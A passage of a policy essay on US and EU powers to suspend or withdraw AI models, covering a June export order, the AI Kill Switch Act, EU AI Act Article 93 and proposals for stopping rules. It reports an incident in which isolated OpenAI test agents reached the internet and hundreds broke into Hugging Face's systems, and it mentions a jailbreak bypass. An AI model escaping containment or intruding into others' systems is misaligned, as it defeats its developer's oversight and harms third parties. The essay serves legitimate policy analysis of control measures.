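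A staged launch would not prove government involvement either. Companies often begin with selected customers because they are short of computing power or want to find faults before the general release. OpenAI was unusually informative about the GPT-5.6 preview, telling customers that the government had asked it to limit access. If developers said in each model's safety document whether officials had reviewed the model, for how long and with what result, outsiders could track how the government used its power without seeing any classified tests.

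It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department has used export controls on another model, because its "is informed" letters are private. The June letter quickly became known because Anthropic had to explain why a popular product had disappeared. Another order withdrawing a popular product would be hard to hide, but a letter that limited a model before its launch, or restricted a specialised version with a few dozen customers, might go unnoticed.

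### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

By late July, Congress was most worried about an AI system escaping its developer's control. During an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Perez, drawing on later investigations, writes that 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

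A power to withdraw released models would not have prevented this incident, because the agents were running in an internal test. An official also could not have ordered the right company to stop in the first few days, because nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. The incident is a good argument for requiring developers to monitor their own tests and report failures quickly.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps for a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce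 Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The maximum penalty would be $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

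The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident that press reports linked to the bill. Lieu was also one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick about the June order. The incident probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to inspire it.

The bill's reach depends on its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarizes this as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. An agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test clearly qualifies. A jailbroken chatbot might qualify, since Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit, but a court could decide that a model following a user's instructions is not out of control. A broad reading would give Homeland Security a much more direct power over Fable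 5 than export law gave the Commerce Department, and that power would apply to American users as well as foreign ones.

Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted any federal law for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws required reports, assessments or disclosures but gave officials no power to interrupt the systems. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

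Other federal proposals deal mainly with what happens before release. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reports that two House members published a draft on 4 June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The draft could reduce total government control while shifting more of it to the federal government.

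### The European power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for specific safety measures if its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026.

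The Act calls these measures requests, as American officials did with GPT-5.6, but it lets the Commission fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can therefore calculate the most it could be fined, which OpenAI could not do in June.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The Act also borrows procedural rights from EU product-safety law. A provider should normally have at least ten working days to respond before officials act. In an emergency, officials can act first but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The EU's courts can review the decision, but a legal challenge does not automatically suspend it.

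These rules address many of the complaints about the June order, but they give officials a lot of discretion. "Necessary and appropriate" is a loose standard for taking a product away from millions of people, and the Commission both investigates the provider and decides what the provider must do.

A separate part of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may press the button and when, or who is responsible if nobody does.

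### Designing a stopping power

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain binding stopping requirements, which suggests that governments have given this problem little attention. He groups the missing rules under four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. In June, only the first had a clear answer, because Anthropic could shut off both models. Lawyers disputed the Commerce Department's authority, and nobody outside government knew how officials had weighed Amazon's report against Anthropic's reply or the British test results.

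The table compares four designs. The last column is the Center for American Progress's proposal to give the president temporary power to restrict models, within limits set by Congress.

| | June export order | August framework | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of evidence | A stated risk, with no evidence published | Classified tests and loosely defined terms | "Necessary and appropriate", with an evaluation needed for some measures | Clear requirements for Congress to write |
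| Notice | Calls the same day | Developer approaches officials before release | Normally ten working days, except in emergencies | Mandatory disclosure of any restriction |
| Review | No ruling, lawsuit dropped | Executive order creates no enforceable rights | EU courts | Courts, and possibly a vote of Congress |
| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | None for a withdrawal | Temporary |
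| Equal application | Two models from one company | Advanced closed models only | All providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Any model, open or closed, under any law |

Perez illustrates the danger of acting too late with an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. A needless stop can also injure riders by making them fall. Similarly, officials may act too late if they must win a court case before suspending a model, but if they never have to justify themselves, they may suspend it without good reason or for too long.

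A law could reduce both risks by requiring review soon after a suspension. For example, officials could suspend a model at once by sending the developer a written finding, with any secret evidence in a sealed annex. The suspension would end after ten days unless they showed a judge that the model posed a danger that other available models did not. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend the June order in court once by the time it lifted the controls.

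A fixed ten-day deadline may be too short to test a complicated jailbreak, and few judges know much about software exploits. An independent testing body could advise them, but CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, so it is not independent. Requiring officials to show that a model adds danger would also make it harder to restrict an ability that several companies had released at about the same time, even if all their models were dangerous. Officials would then need a rule covering all of them.

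The law should also set out how a suspension ends, which most stopping rules fail to do. Perez gives the June case some credit for this, because access returned in stages and depended on evidence that Anthropic had blocked the bypass.

### How far the June powers lasted

Trump had already ordered the voluntary framework before Amazon reported a bypass, so officials would probably have had it anyway. Its existence alone is therefore poor evidence that the emergency expanded state power.

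After June, companies knew that the Commerce Department was willing to stretch export law to take a model off the market, and the department kept an express right to do so again in Anthropic's case. Less than two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI accepted an approval process that it openly disliked, which is the best evidence that this knowledge changed behaviour. This fits the consolidation explanation, which predicts that developers would begin asking permission where no law required it. OpenAI might still have agreed to a short delay without the Anthropic precedent, but Lutnick's reported warning would have carried much less weight.

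Some developments suggest that the government is pulling back. Both companies' models were generally available by 9 July, the framework does not restrict open models, and a White House official denied on the record that companies need permission to release models. Developers could quote this denial if officials later refuse a release, but they could not enforce it in court.

The Kill Switch Act would give the government more formal power than any of this, but it is better described as an attempt at lawful protection because legislators can debate its terms and vote it down. Barnett gives a reason not to wait too long: AI becomes harder to restrain as societies come to depend on it, and that dependence is difficult to reverse. The argument supports keeping some ability to stop dangerous systems, but it does not require officials to keep the rules secret. By mid-October, officials had not publicly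 indicated when they would release the rules.
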